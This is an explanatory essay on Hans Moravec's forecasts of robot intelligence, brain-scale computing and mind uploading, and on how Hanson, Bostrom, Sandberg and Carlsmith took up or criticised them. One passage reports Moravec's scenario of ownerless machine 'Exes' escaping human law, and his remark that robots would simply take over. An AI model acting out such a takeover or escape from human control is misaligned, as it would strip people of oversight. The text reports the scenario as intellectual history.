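# Hans Moravec's forecasts of mind transfer and machine descendants, and what later forecasters kept

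## Hans Moravec's books and the later work they are compared with

Hans Moravec is a roboticist who spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University, where he built robots that find their own way around. Readers outside robotics know him for his forecasts from the 1980s and 1990s. He argued that robots would match and then surpass people, that people could move their minds into machines, and that minds of human and machine origin would end up competing in space. Many of the same images appear in later work by the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Hanson has asked what would happen to wages and population once a computer could run a copy of a human mind. Bostrom has studied, among much else, futures in which many powerful agents compete and none can set rules for the rest.

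The similarity of these images does not by itself show that Hanson and Bostrom got them from Moravec. The record of who read whom is unusually good for Hanson but sparse for Bostrom.

### A robot builder and his forecasts

Moravec was born in 1948 in Kautzen, Austria, and grew up in Montreal. He built his first robot at the age of ten out of tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor, according to his curriculum vitae, Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans P. Moravec*. He took his doctorate at Stanford in 1980 under Tom Binford and John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. His doctoral robot carried a television camera, and a large computer steered it by remote control through cluttered rooms. *Superhumanism*, Platt's magazine profile, reports Moravec's own tally that the robot needed five hours to cover 90 feet and succeeded three times out of four. Moravec directed the Mobile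 Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon from 1980 to 2005. His breakthrough there came in 1984, when he replaced expensive cameras with ten-dollar ultrasonic range finders and had the robot map the space around it instead of trying to identify the objects in it.

Moravec was already writing about the long-term future of thinking machines in the 1970s. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) wrote that these machines would extend the human mind as engines had extended human muscle. The science-fiction magazine *Analog* printed the essay in February 1979. Moravec (1978) started from the same comparison in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, which was published in a 1982 anthology. "Dualism Through Reductionism", which his CV lists as "Dualism from Reductionism", began as a paper for a Yale symposium in March 1986 and was published in 1987. It is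 an early statement of his view that a person is the pattern and process in a body, not the matter that carries it. His hopes for mind transfer rest on this view of personal identity.

Moravec (1988) set out the forecasts at book length in *Mind Children*. Harvard University Press published it that October, and translations into six languages followed. Moravec (1992) argued in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, written that May for a talk to the American Library Association, that machines would inherit space because human bodies suit only the Earth. In a covering note to one copy, he mentioned a sequel to *Mind Children*, "The Age of Mind", which he expected Bantam to publish in about a year. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) was a chapter of that sequel. No Bantam book appears on his CV. His next book was *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, from Oxford University Press, which his CV dates to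 November 1998 and his Carnegie Mellon University home page, *Hans Moravec*, dates to 1999. Some of his readers therefore knew his later ideas about five years before *Robot* came out, so dating his influence from that book puts it too late.

Together, the texts describe a single sequence of events. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, held that culture, which now accumulates knowledge far faster than genes do, would soon have machines to carry it further without human bodies. Computers would equal the brain's power within a few decades, and robots would progress from the abilities of animals to those of people. By about 2040, people would do no job better than robots. Companies would run themselves, and people would live on the taxes those companies paid. Some companies would move work into space, where a parent firm's bankruptcy might leave a colony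 of intelligent machines without an owner. People who wanted more than a comfortable retirement could give up their human status and follow. Moravec called these ex-companies and ex-humans Exes. They would live in space, without Earth's laws or support, and compete for room and matter. Those who got the most thought out of the least matter would win. Eventually, their whole expanding region would become a single web of computation, with simulations of the old Earth and its people within it.

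Most people who wrote about *Mind Children* reacted to it strongly. Platt reported that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called the book as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in *The New York Review of Books*. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, praised Moravec to Platt as beyond the wildest extremes of the other technological optimists. Moravec debated Weizenbaum at Villanova University and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus at a New York museum in 1990, and he faced Penrose on television in January 1991.

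Since 2000 Moravec has mostly gone back to robot vision, the problem he started with. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded his work on three-dimensional vision until the end of 2002. In 2003 he founded Seegrid with Scott Friedman to sell the results, and he became its chief scientist. Carnegie Mellon University's *Vision* describes the product as unmanned industrial trucks and tractors that steer by a three-dimensional grid map, without wires, tapes or lasers. His CV lists two general articles on robots from 2003, one of them for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but no third book of forecasts.

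### Uploading, emulation and multipolar scenarios

Uploading means moving or copying a person's mind into a computer. Moravec also called it transmigration, mind transfer or downloading. In his best-known description, a robot surgeon operates on a conscious patient, removing the brain in layers and simulating each layer's neurons as it goes, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a machine. Later writers more often describe scanning a whole brain and then building a copy from the scan. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) describes first scanning a particular brain in sufficient detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of tissue to automated microscopes. The next steps are to reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan, combine it with computational models of each type of neuron, and run the whole structure on a powerful computer.

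The result is an emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that behaves as that brain would. Hanson's short form is "em", though in the 1990s he still wrote "upload". In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) wrote that researchers must be able to identify small units of the brain (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) and predict how each unit's state changes as it interacts with its neighbours. They must also record every unit's state and connections in one actual brain. If the model of each unit is good enough, the assembled model should respond to inputs much as the original brain would, even if it gets many details wrong. Nobody has to understand how the brain thinks. Hanson compares the job to moving software to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if she knows the language it is written in.

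Hanson's definition leaves open whether the model feels anything; he grants that some people will doubt it, and answers only that the model must act as if it did. That is enough for an economist, because an employer pays for what a worker does, but Moravec's patient on the operating table also wants to know who will wake up. Much of the disagreement about uploading comes from people using arguments about behavior to settle the question of identity, or the reverse.

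Emulation economics combines the behavioural definition with fairly standard economic theory. If a model of a skilled lawyer can do the lawyer's work, and a factory can run as many copies as it has computers for, then labour can be manufactured. Hanson works out the consequences for population, investment and politics, and for wages, which he expects to fall steeply. The main works are the 1994 essay and his book *The Age of Em* (2016).

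A multipolar scenario is a future in which many independent powers, such as states, companies, artificial intelligences or emulations, compete and none can set rules for all. Bostrom calls the opposite case, a world with a single decision-making power at the top, a singleton. His main work on the subject is *Superintelligence* (2014), and in a 2004 paper he considered what competition might do to uploaded minds. The subject overlaps with Hanson's, since an economy of competing emulations under no common authority is multipolar. Moravec's outer space is roughly multipolar too, but his Earth is a less clear case, because human voters there write the laws that are built into the robot companies, and the companies police one another.

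### Who read whom

Moravec and Hanson came into contact through the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists with strong libertarian leanings. Max More and Tom Morrow started its magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988. The circle also ran a mailing list, and Bostrom recalls Hanson as one of its more thoughtful regulars. *Extropy* printed Moravec's "Time Travel and Computing" in July 1992, reprinted his "Pigs in Cyberspace" early in 1993, and published Hanson's essay on uploads in 1994. On 30 April 1994 Moravec gave the keynote speech, "The Age of Robots", at the Extropy Institute's first conference in Sunnyvale, California.

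By then Hanson had already criticized that text in detail. Moravec had sent the chapter to the mailing list, and Hanson's review of 25 July 1993, preserved in the Extropians Digest (1993), quotes it passage by passage and objects to nearly every passage. He thought Moravec "a bit sloppier in his economics and political science than in his physics", a fault he saw in almost all futurists and one reason he gave for wanting to study those subjects himself. His main complaint was that Moravec had put a peaceful welfare state on Earth and a free-for-all in space, although the two places hardly differ enough to support such different politics.

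Moravec answered the next day, in the following issue of the Extropians Digest. He argued that economists already disagree so much about human nature that nobody should rely heavily on their opinions once it starts to change. He partly conceded the main complaint, saying that in the easiest future the robots would simply take over and that his protected Earth was temporary. He then posted the opening of the next chapter so that Hanson could read the end of the story too.

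Hanson's essay *If Uploads Come First* probably retains a trace of this argument. On the evening of his review, Hanson also posted a note on why rich people work. Its examples were a slave-owner, who has little reason to work, and a tribe that lives by a few hours of hunting and berry-picking a week, which he took from Moravec's chapter. In the essay, dated 8 March 1994, he wrote that owning loyal machines of human ability would be like owning a hundred skilled slaves, so there would be hardly any point in working. A footnote sketches an economic model that accounts for leisure among slave-owners and foraging tribes. Other people on the list were also speculating about automation that month, so Moravec was not the only prompt. If the passage does go back to him, Hanson carried over his own correction of Moravec rather than one of Moravec's ideas.

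The essay itself gives mixed evidence. Hanson thanks a dozen people for comments on earlier drafts, including Moravec, More and Vinge, but none of the seven entries in his reference list is by Moravec. He refers readers to a technical report by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle for the feasibility of taking a brain apart and modelling it, and to *The Silicon Man*, a novel by Charles Platt, who also profiled Moravec, for a fictional version.

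A mailing-list message from six years later is further direct evidence. In *Re: Moravec article available*, Hanson (2000) copied out a long passage that he "especially liked" from Moravec's 1988 essay "Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction". Moravec argues there that immortals could not stay as they are, because competitors keep raising the standard for survival and so push every survivor to change in directions it did not choose.

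Bostrom's links to Moravec are fewer, and they concern a different question, when machines will match people. Moravec wrote *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) at Bostrom's invitation for the first volume of a new transhumanist journal. In his 2005 history, Bostrom lists Moravec, Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and himself among those who had given reasons to think that human-level artificial intelligence could arrive in the first half of this century. Neither link shows that Bostrom took the idea of many competing minds from Moravec.

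Each image should therefore be graded separately. An image counts as passed on if the later writer cites Moravec for it or acknowledges his help with it. It counts as probably passed on if a writer known to have read Moravec, as Hanson had by July 1993, repeats his argument as well as the picture. Any other likeness counts as a resemblance.

Hanson's thanks show that Moravec read a draft, but not how much he influenced it, since Hanson would have owed him the same thanks for correcting a single number. Many of these images also appeared elsewhere, including in Platt's novel and in the discussions on the list, which Hanson credits in general terms. A missing citation is also weak evidence that Moravec had no influence, at least in a magazine essay with seven references.

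## The timetable: brain-scale computers and four generations of robots

Moravec based the dates in his forecasts on a single estimate of how much computing the human brain does. He used a graph of falling computer prices to predict when a machine of equal power would be cheap enough to put in a robot. Later writers still use adjusted versions of his estimate, although several of his dates for robots have already passed.

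### From one retina to a whole brain

The retina is the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. In the 1980s neuroscientists understood it better than any other major part of the human nervous system. About 100 million photocells catch the light, further layers of cells average and compare their signals, and a million ganglion cells send the results down the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell reports about ten times a second on one small patch of the image, signalling a spot, an edge or a movement. Programs that find the same features in television pictures need at least 100 instructions for each result. The retina therefore does the work of

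1,000,000 nerve outputs × 10 results a second × 100 instructions = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). In 1989 that was about the power of the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer.

Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 10,000 to get one for the whole brain, a compromise between two ratios. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are unusually small. He therefore estimated the brain's computing power at 10 trillion instructions a second, or 10 million MIPS, about a million times that of a typical desktop computer of the time.

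A decade later Moravec (1998) dropped the compromise. In *Power and Presence*, the third chapter of *Robot*, he took the brain to be 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gave 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second. His figure for the retina had not changed, so the tenfold rise came entirely from the multiplier. In *Rise of the Robots*, an article from about 1999, Moravec reached the same round number by comparing weights. The image-processing layer of the retina weighs 0.02 gram, and the brain weighs 75,000 times as much. Scaling up from the retina to the brain was the weak step, and Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, called it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

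Moravec checked his brain estimate in two ways. The first used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a guess of a third would have fitted a brain estimate of 10 million MIPS just as well. The second check used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses holds about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers that people find comfortable to use have about one megabyte for each MIPS, so this matches his estimate of 100 million MIPS, but the figure of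 one byte per synapse is also a guess.

Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS is the computing power needed to match what the brain does, without simulating how its cells do it. Spread over 100 billion neurons, it comes to 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. He acknowledged that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. He was assuming efficient programs that each do the work of a group of a thousand neurons. Such programs could run a robot with its own mind, but copying a particular person's brain might take far more computing power.

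### When a brain's worth of computing would be cheap

Since the start of the twentieth century, the cost of a given amount of calculation had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years. To reach 10 trillion instructions a second, a supercomputer of 1989 had to improve 10,000-fold, which at that rate would take about 27 years, until around 2016. A desk computer had to improve a millionfold, which would take 40 years, until about 2029. Moravec himself wrote "a little over twenty years" for the supercomputer, slightly less than his own trend implies.

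In an earlier essay on intelligent machines, written in the 1970s, Moravec concluded that existing technology could close the millionfold gap between computers and brains in ten years. He estimated the brain's computing power at a trillion operations a second by counting switching events. According to Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he imagined wiring together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, for a few billion dollars and with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the end of the decade no such programme was in sight, and he extended his estimate to about 20 years, provided that people put in as much effort as went into the weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s he had given up on such an effort too and relied on falling prices alone. He forecast that a $10,000 computer would perform 10 trillion operations a second by about 2020 or 2030.

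Raising the target to 100 trillion barely changed Moravec's date, because the price of computing had begun to fall faster. The computing power a given sum could buy doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. He now expected a $1,000 personal computer to match the brain by about 2030.

Moravec's timetable depends on the price of computing as much as its power. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power, but he doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. A mobile robot's computer would at best replace a driver who cost perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour.

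Moravec used the same economics to explain the poor record of artificial intelligence. Computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the machines that AI researchers could afford stayed at about 1 MIPS. Their budgets shrank, and as prices fell they bought computers of the same power for more people, moving from supercomputers to shared million-dollar machines and finally to a workstation on each desk. After 1990 there was nothing cheaper to move to, and the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Moravec pointed out that machines began to read text, recognize speech and drive across country in those same years.

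### Why perception is harder than reasoning

Moravec also needed a way to get from cheap computers to minds. He found one in what people now call Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers easily do things people find hard but do badly at things any toddler can do.

By 1965 programs could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to their computers, but the best control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, when they succeeded at all. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) estimated that the average computer of 1991 was roughly a million times better than people at arithmetic, about level with them in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense. Calculations of pi show the gap in arithmetic. In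 1873 William Shanks published pi to 707 decimal places after several years of work by hand, and every digit past the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a new computer calculated pi to more than a billion places during tests lasting a few months.

He explains this by evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw and moved badly died, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it clumsily, with tissue that evolved for other work. He wrote in 2003 that a person doing sums uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. If a surgeon could rewire those neurons into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, the patient would calculate a million times faster than a 1-MIPS computer. So reasoning seems harder than perception only because people are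 much worse at it.

Machines should therefore overtake people at different tasks at different times. In 1998 Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and improving machines as water rising over it. Arithmetic and rote memory were lowlands, already flooded. Chess and theorem-proving were foothills that the water had just reached. The peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which he expected the water to cover within another half century.

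He therefore thought robots were the quickest route to a complete mind, because they cannot avoid the hard part. Researchers would add abilities in roughly the order in which animals acquired them, while the AI industry went on perfecting reasoning separately, and the two would merge at the end. He used this parallel to estimate a date. Animals took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains like a guppy's, and robots had covered similar ground in about 20 years. At that rate, the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry might take robots about 35 years. This assumes that steps that took evolution longer are proportionally harder for engineers, and his only evidence for that was the 200-million-year period he had used to set the rate.

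### Four generations of universal robots

A universal robot, in Moravec's sense, is a mass-produced machine that does many physical jobs by running different programs, as a personal computer does many office jobs. He sorted these robots into four generations, which *The Age of Robots* describes most fully. In *Rise of the Robots* and *Robots, After All* he kept the abilities but changed the numbers.

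| Generation | New ability | 1993 | About 1999 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Perception, handling, moving about | 2000–2010; 1,000 MIPS | By 2010; 5,000 MIPS | Perhaps 2020; 10,000 MIPS |
| Second | Learning on the job | 2010–2020; 30,000 MIPS | 100,000 MIPS | Within about 30 years; 300,000 MIPS |
| Third | Modelling the world | 2020–2030; 1 million MIPS | 5 million MIPS | Within about 40 years; 10 million MIPS |
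| Fourth | Reasoning | 2030–2040; 3 million MIPS | By 2040; 100 million MIPS | Possibly within 50 years; 300 million MIPS |

The first generation would navigate buildings made for people, climb stairs, and recognize and pick up everyday objects. Moravec compared its brainpower to a reptile's, but its programs would leave it with "the personality of a washing machine". It would do only what the program listed. If a robot cooking in a cramped kitchen kept banging its elbow, the owner would have to move the work or ask the software company for a fix.

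Moravec's second-generation robots would adjust their own behavior. In his 1991 version, each step of a robot's program has several alternatives, such as chopping with the right hand or the left, and each alternative has a number for how desirable it is. Separate "pain" programs detect problems such as collisions or flat batteries and lower the numbers of whatever the robot has just tried, while "pleasure" programs raise them after a job well done. An owner could also train the robot by saying "good" and "bad". Moravec warned that such a robot might learn warning signs, then warnings of those warnings. Unless the signals weakened along the chain, it could develop a crippling phobia or addiction.

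This kind of learning takes many real mistakes. The third generation would make most of its mistakes in a running simulation of itself and its surroundings. It would rehearse a job such as cooking a dish many times before doing it, and it could simulate events slightly ahead of time and stop an action that was about to go wrong. It could also learn by watching other robots and people, because its simulation would include them. Moravec called this "a kind of consciousness". In his example, a robot asked about the candles on a table consults its model of the household and explains that it set them out to please an owner who enjoys eating by candlelight.

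The fourth generation adds reasoning, much of it supplied by the AI industry. The simulation keeps a labelled description of the world that a reasoning program can use, whereas raw camera data would overwhelm it. If the robot is told that the bath is running, it adds flowing water to its model, finds that the simulated tub overflows, and goes to turn off the tap. Such a robot could also accept a goal as general as earning a living.

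In each generation, factory supercomputers would do the most computationally demanding learning. In 1993 Moravec assumed they would have about 100 times the power of a robot's own computer, and he expected the next generation of robots to do this learning on board. A robot would leave the factory already trained, and training it would take far more computing than running it.

In the table, the "human-class" robot from the 1993 forecast has 3 million MIPS, less than a third of Moravec's own estimate for a brain at the time. The dates for *Robot* come partly from a review. Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*, reports that the book spaced the generations about ten years apart and expected 100 trillion instructions a second to be available around 2020, provided that chips kept improving a little longer than the industry expected. Between 1993 and 2003, the forecast arrival of the first robot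 slipped from 2000–2010 to 2020.

### What his reviewers objected to

The journal that published Moravec's hardware forecast in 1998 also printed comments with his replies. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) wrote that the article had made him consider becoming much more hopeful about AI, but complained that it did not anticipate objections. Moravec agreed, describing himself as "better at making up ideas than fighting for them".

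Hanson asked whose computer sets the pace of progress. If it is the one on each researcher's desk, a government could speed up progress by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied that moving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would gain about seven years, but that the political fallout would probably cost 90% of the funding. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, the change would be progress even with that loss. Moravec then built a small model in which a thousand researchers each have a workstation that starts at 100 MIPS and doubles in power every year. They have human-scale machines in year 20, while ten researchers with the same total budget have them in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make enough trials, because discovery depends on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson answered that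 the model still lacked the essential part, the rate of successful trials for a given number of people and machines.

Moravec had first claimed that computing power sets the pace of AI, but by the end of this exchange his argument also required a large supply of human trial and error. He argued in his defence that computing was the scarcer of the two under the conditions of 1998.

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Moravec's evidence came from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, and Hanson noted that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought raw speed limited them. Those researchers had chosen problems they believed were limited by how much a program knows, and there was no particular reason to expect faster machines to help with those. Moravec thought they had made a giant mistake by working only on the conscious surface of thought, and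 that the intuition underneath needs trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of knowledge. He never explained how faster computers would supply the knowledge, beyond hoping that a robot industry would gather it.

Wlodzislaw Duch, who works on computational intelligence, recalled the Fifth Generation project, which advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would do but produced little. Moravec replied that nobody expects a mouse to think like a person, though its brain is only 1,000 times smaller. He said early AI computers had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million.

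In the same commentaries, Anders Sandberg, later co-author of the main technical study of brain emulation, argued that the retina is a poor guide to the cortex because it is flat, regular and highly optimized, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional web. He preferred scaling by neurons and concluded that 100 million MIPS might be ten or a hundred times too small. But his own ratio, in which the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as a retina, gives a lower figure of 1 to 10 million MIPS. He did get a higher figure, 10 billion MIPS, from a separate calculation based on 100 million cortical columns (clusters of about 100 neurons), each linked to 1% of the others, with each link carrying 100 spikes a second.

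Moravec defended scaling from the retina to the brain by volume, arguing that evolution can as easily build one large neuron as two small ones from the same amount of material, so it should maximize computation per unit of volume. He admitted that the retina might mislead in either direction. Evolution may have packed it unusually tightly because it must stay thin, which would make his brain estimate too high, or the need for transparency may have limited its computing power, which would make the estimate too low.

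### The dates compared with 2026

Computing power has kept close to his schedule, and the largest machines ran ahead of it. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second, about twelve years before the date his 1989 slope implies for a supercomputer. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, lists the V100, an Nvidia processor, at about 100 trillion operations a second for roughly $10,000. That is ten times the power Moravec forecast for that price in the mid-1980s, and it came at the early end of his range of dates, though the V100 is a component and he meant a whole computer. His later goal was 10 trillion operations a second for $1,000 by about 2030. In January 2025 Nvidia released the RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, rated at a peak of about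 100 trillion operations a second, with a list price of $1,999.

These ratings overstate the hardware's performance because they count simple arithmetic at full speed, whereas Moravec's MIPS were an average over varied work. The larger shortfall is memory. By his rule of one megabyte per MIPS, a brain-scale machine needs 100 million megabytes, and the 2025 card has about 32,000. Carlsmith likewise warns that a machine matching the brain would need enough memory, and fast enough access to it, as well as processing speed.

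Robots have fallen behind Moravec's timetable. In 2003 he described a small vacuum cleaner that would learn its way around a home, clean when people were out and empty itself at a docking station, and such machines are now ordinary purchases. The next step was a person-sized machine that could do "almost any simple chore" by about 2020, and no household can yet buy one that does so unaided. Humanoid robots are on sale, but when the company 1X opened orders for its household model Neo in October 2025, it planned for remote human operators to guide the machine through chores it had not learned.

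By Moravec's own figures, lack of computing power cannot explain the delay. He asked for 10,000 MIPS in a first-generation robot, and an ordinary laptop has exceeded that for years. In *Rise of the Robots*, he wrote that it would count against his view if robots still lacked particular animal or human skills once their computers could match a whole brain. Household robots do not yet meet that condition, because they do not carry brain-scale computers. But he expected a lizard's skills to need only a ten-thousandth of that power. Either he badly underestimated what a lizard's brain does, in which case the retina is a poor basis for estimating brain power, or the obstacle is knowledge and training, as Hanson and Duch suspected.

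His faith in scale has held up better for reasoning and language. Carlsmith names the growth of available computing as a key contributor to recent progress in AI. Programs that learn mainly from text now hold conversations, write software and prove theorems, so machines reached much of the fourth generation's reasoning before anyone had built a good first-generation body. This order fits the paradox, but he had forecast the reverse for his robots. He thought that language would gain its depth from simulators tuned by working robots, and that ordinary computers would then adopt it. Conversation also came within reach of machines well before hand-eye coordination, although he had drawn the two as neighbouring peaks.

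### The estimate in later work

Of Moravec's forecasts, the brain estimate has the best-documented influence on later work. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) cites it as the lower end of a range. For the upper end, Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷ operations a second, a thousand times Moravec's 10¹⁴. He thought the difference could reflect redundancy, since large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. He saw no reason to think the retina was more redundant than the cortex, and some reason to think it was less so, because evolution has had longer to perfect simple functions such as edge detection.

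Bostrom then applied the trend in computer speed. He forecast that the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024, and that AI researchers might wait up to another decade for machines of that power. Supercomputers reached both figures on schedule. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, as Bostrom noted in a postscript, and Carlsmith puts the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. Bostrom also adopted Moravec's explanation for AI's decades of slow progress, quoting him at length on the field's confinement to insect-level computers. He did not adopt Moravec's robots, and preferred to learn the brain's basic architecture and learning rules from neuroscience and implement them in a computer. He guessed this might be possible by 2012.

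He also saw a difficulty with the lower figure. Using only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron requires replacing whole thousand-neuron modules with efficient programs. Engineers may not know how to write those programs until they have a working artificial brain to study, so the version that needs less computing power could arrive second. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

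Carlsmith's report includes Moravec's approach, scaling up from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, as one of four ways to estimate the brain's computing power. It gives this approach less weight than counting the operations of neurons and synapses, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and partly because nobody is sure how much computing it would take to fully replicate the retina's work. Estimates based on recent neural-network models of retinal cells are higher. Carlsmith still finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible, and thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough. That is ten times Moravec's later figure and is based mostly on different evidence.

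The larger change is Carlsmith's emphasis that an AI system has to learn before it can work, and that learning takes far more computation. One image-recognition network needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train. Moravec had allowed for heavy computation in training at the factory, but with supercomputers only 100 times as powerful as the robot, or at most 1,000 times in a 1998 version of his forecast. The year a brain-scale computer goes on sale is therefore a poor guide to when anyone will have a program worth running on it.

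Estimates for uploading are higher still. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), usually known as the Roadmap, reported on a 2007 workshop in Oxford. An emulation in their sense has to reproduce the brain's inner workings, whereas Moravec's robot needed only equal abilities, so the computing power required depends on how much biological detail matters. AI Impacts (2015), a project that collects evidence on the future of AI, reports that the workshop's participants found three levels of detail most plausible, and its *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives the Roadmap's figures for each. A model of individual spiking neurons needs 10¹⁸ operations a second, one that includes the cells' electrical behaviour needs 10²², and one that also tracks their chemistry needs 10²⁵.

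Even the lowest of these is 10,000 times Moravec's 100 trillion. The Roadmap also estimates the earliest year in which $1 million would buy each amount of computing. For the simplest model, that year is 2019 if one extrapolates from supercomputers and 2042 if one extrapolates from commodity machines. For the chemical model, the years are 2044 and 2087. A robot only has to do what people can do, but mind transfer requires a model of the patient's own brain, and the hardware to run it may arrive decades later.

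## Replacing a brain piece by piece

Moravec wanted people to be able to keep up with the machines. In 1989 he wrote that long life would lose much of its point if human minds could take in the machines' discoveries only as baby talk. He rejected two milder remedies. Genetic engineers might improve the brain, but its neurons would still switch less than a thousand times a second, while the computer parts of the 1980s already switched billions of times. Surgeons might move a whole brain into a robot body, but its intelligence would stay as limited as before. He proposed instead to move the mind out of the brain, and his best-known method was to replace the brain a little at a time while its owner was awake.

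### Three versions of the operation

Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes the version in which the surgeon takes the smallest steps. The patient lies beside a computer that could run a human mind but has no program yet. An anaesthetic numbs the skull but leaves the patient fully conscious. A robot surgeon opens the skull, chooses a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface, and uses magnetic resonance, radio antennas and ultrasound to map its structure and chemistry without harming it. The surgeon writes a program that models the clump, runs it on a small part of the computer, and feeds it the signals the real clump is receiving. Once the patient and the surgeon agree that the program responds as the neurons do, the surgeon puts tiny relays between the clump and the rest of the brain. The patient can then press a button to switch from the neurons to the simulation and release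 it to switch back, and should feel no difference. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the clump and starts on its neighbour.

A brain of 100 billion neurons contains a billion clumps of 100 neurons each. A patient who tested one clump every second without sleeping would need more than thirty years to test them all.

The surgeon in *Mind Children* works faster because it replaces the brain in layers. It rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain and scans the first few millimetres. It models the top layer of tissue, compares the model's signals with the real ones on a screen, and adjusts the program until they match almost perfectly. When the patient presses the button, electrodes in the hand, rather than relays, override the neighbouring neurons and inject the simulation's output wherever the tissue would have sent its own. After the switch becomes permanent,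 the old tissue still reacts to its inputs, but its output has no effect, and the hand cuts it out and suctions it away. The hand then sinks a fraction of a millimetre and repeats the process. It would reach the bottom after a few hundred layers. Once the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws its hand, and the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. The patient experiences a moment of darkness and quiet, then opens a new pair of eyes.

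In "Pigs in Cyberspace", Moravec replaced the surgeon and the single operation with a gradual process. People first wear a harness that lets them see, hear and act through a distant robot. Later, electronics connect directly to their nerves, and most of the body becomes unnecessary, leaving a brain on life support that rents bodies as it needs them. When parts of this brain begin to fail with age, its owner replaces them with the same kind of electronics, bit by bit, until nothing biological remains. Each new part only has to work as well as the failing one, and Moravec expected the owner's thoughts to become clearer than ever. This process gives up the exact match that the button was supposed to check, but people might accept it one repair at a time, as they accept artificial hips.

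The basic idea is much older than Moravec. Sandberg and Bostrom trace it to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who wrote in 1929 that replacing an organic brain cell with a synthetic one would not break the continuity of consciousness. They credit *Mind Children* with the first popular account of a technical procedure, which they call neuron-by-neuron replacement, although Moravec's surgeon works on one clump or layer at a time. By 1994 enthusiasts were calling the operation the Moravec procedure. Strout (1994), in *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, a page on an early website about uploading, described it in a paragraph, called it a neat idea and added that "the complications here boggle the mind".

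### A scan, a mimic and a cable

Moravec also described methods for patients who disliked surgery. In the simplest, a machine would scan the whole brain in one pass and build the new person while the patient waited.

In another of Moravec's scenarios, the customer wears a small computer, perhaps as a pair of glasses, through the prime of life. The computer starts with general knowledge of human minds, the wearer's genes and any available biographical details. It then watches and listens, and perhaps monitors brainwaves, until it can predict the wearer's every response and pass for the wearer when friends telephone. When the wearer dies, it goes into a robot body and takes over the wearer's life.

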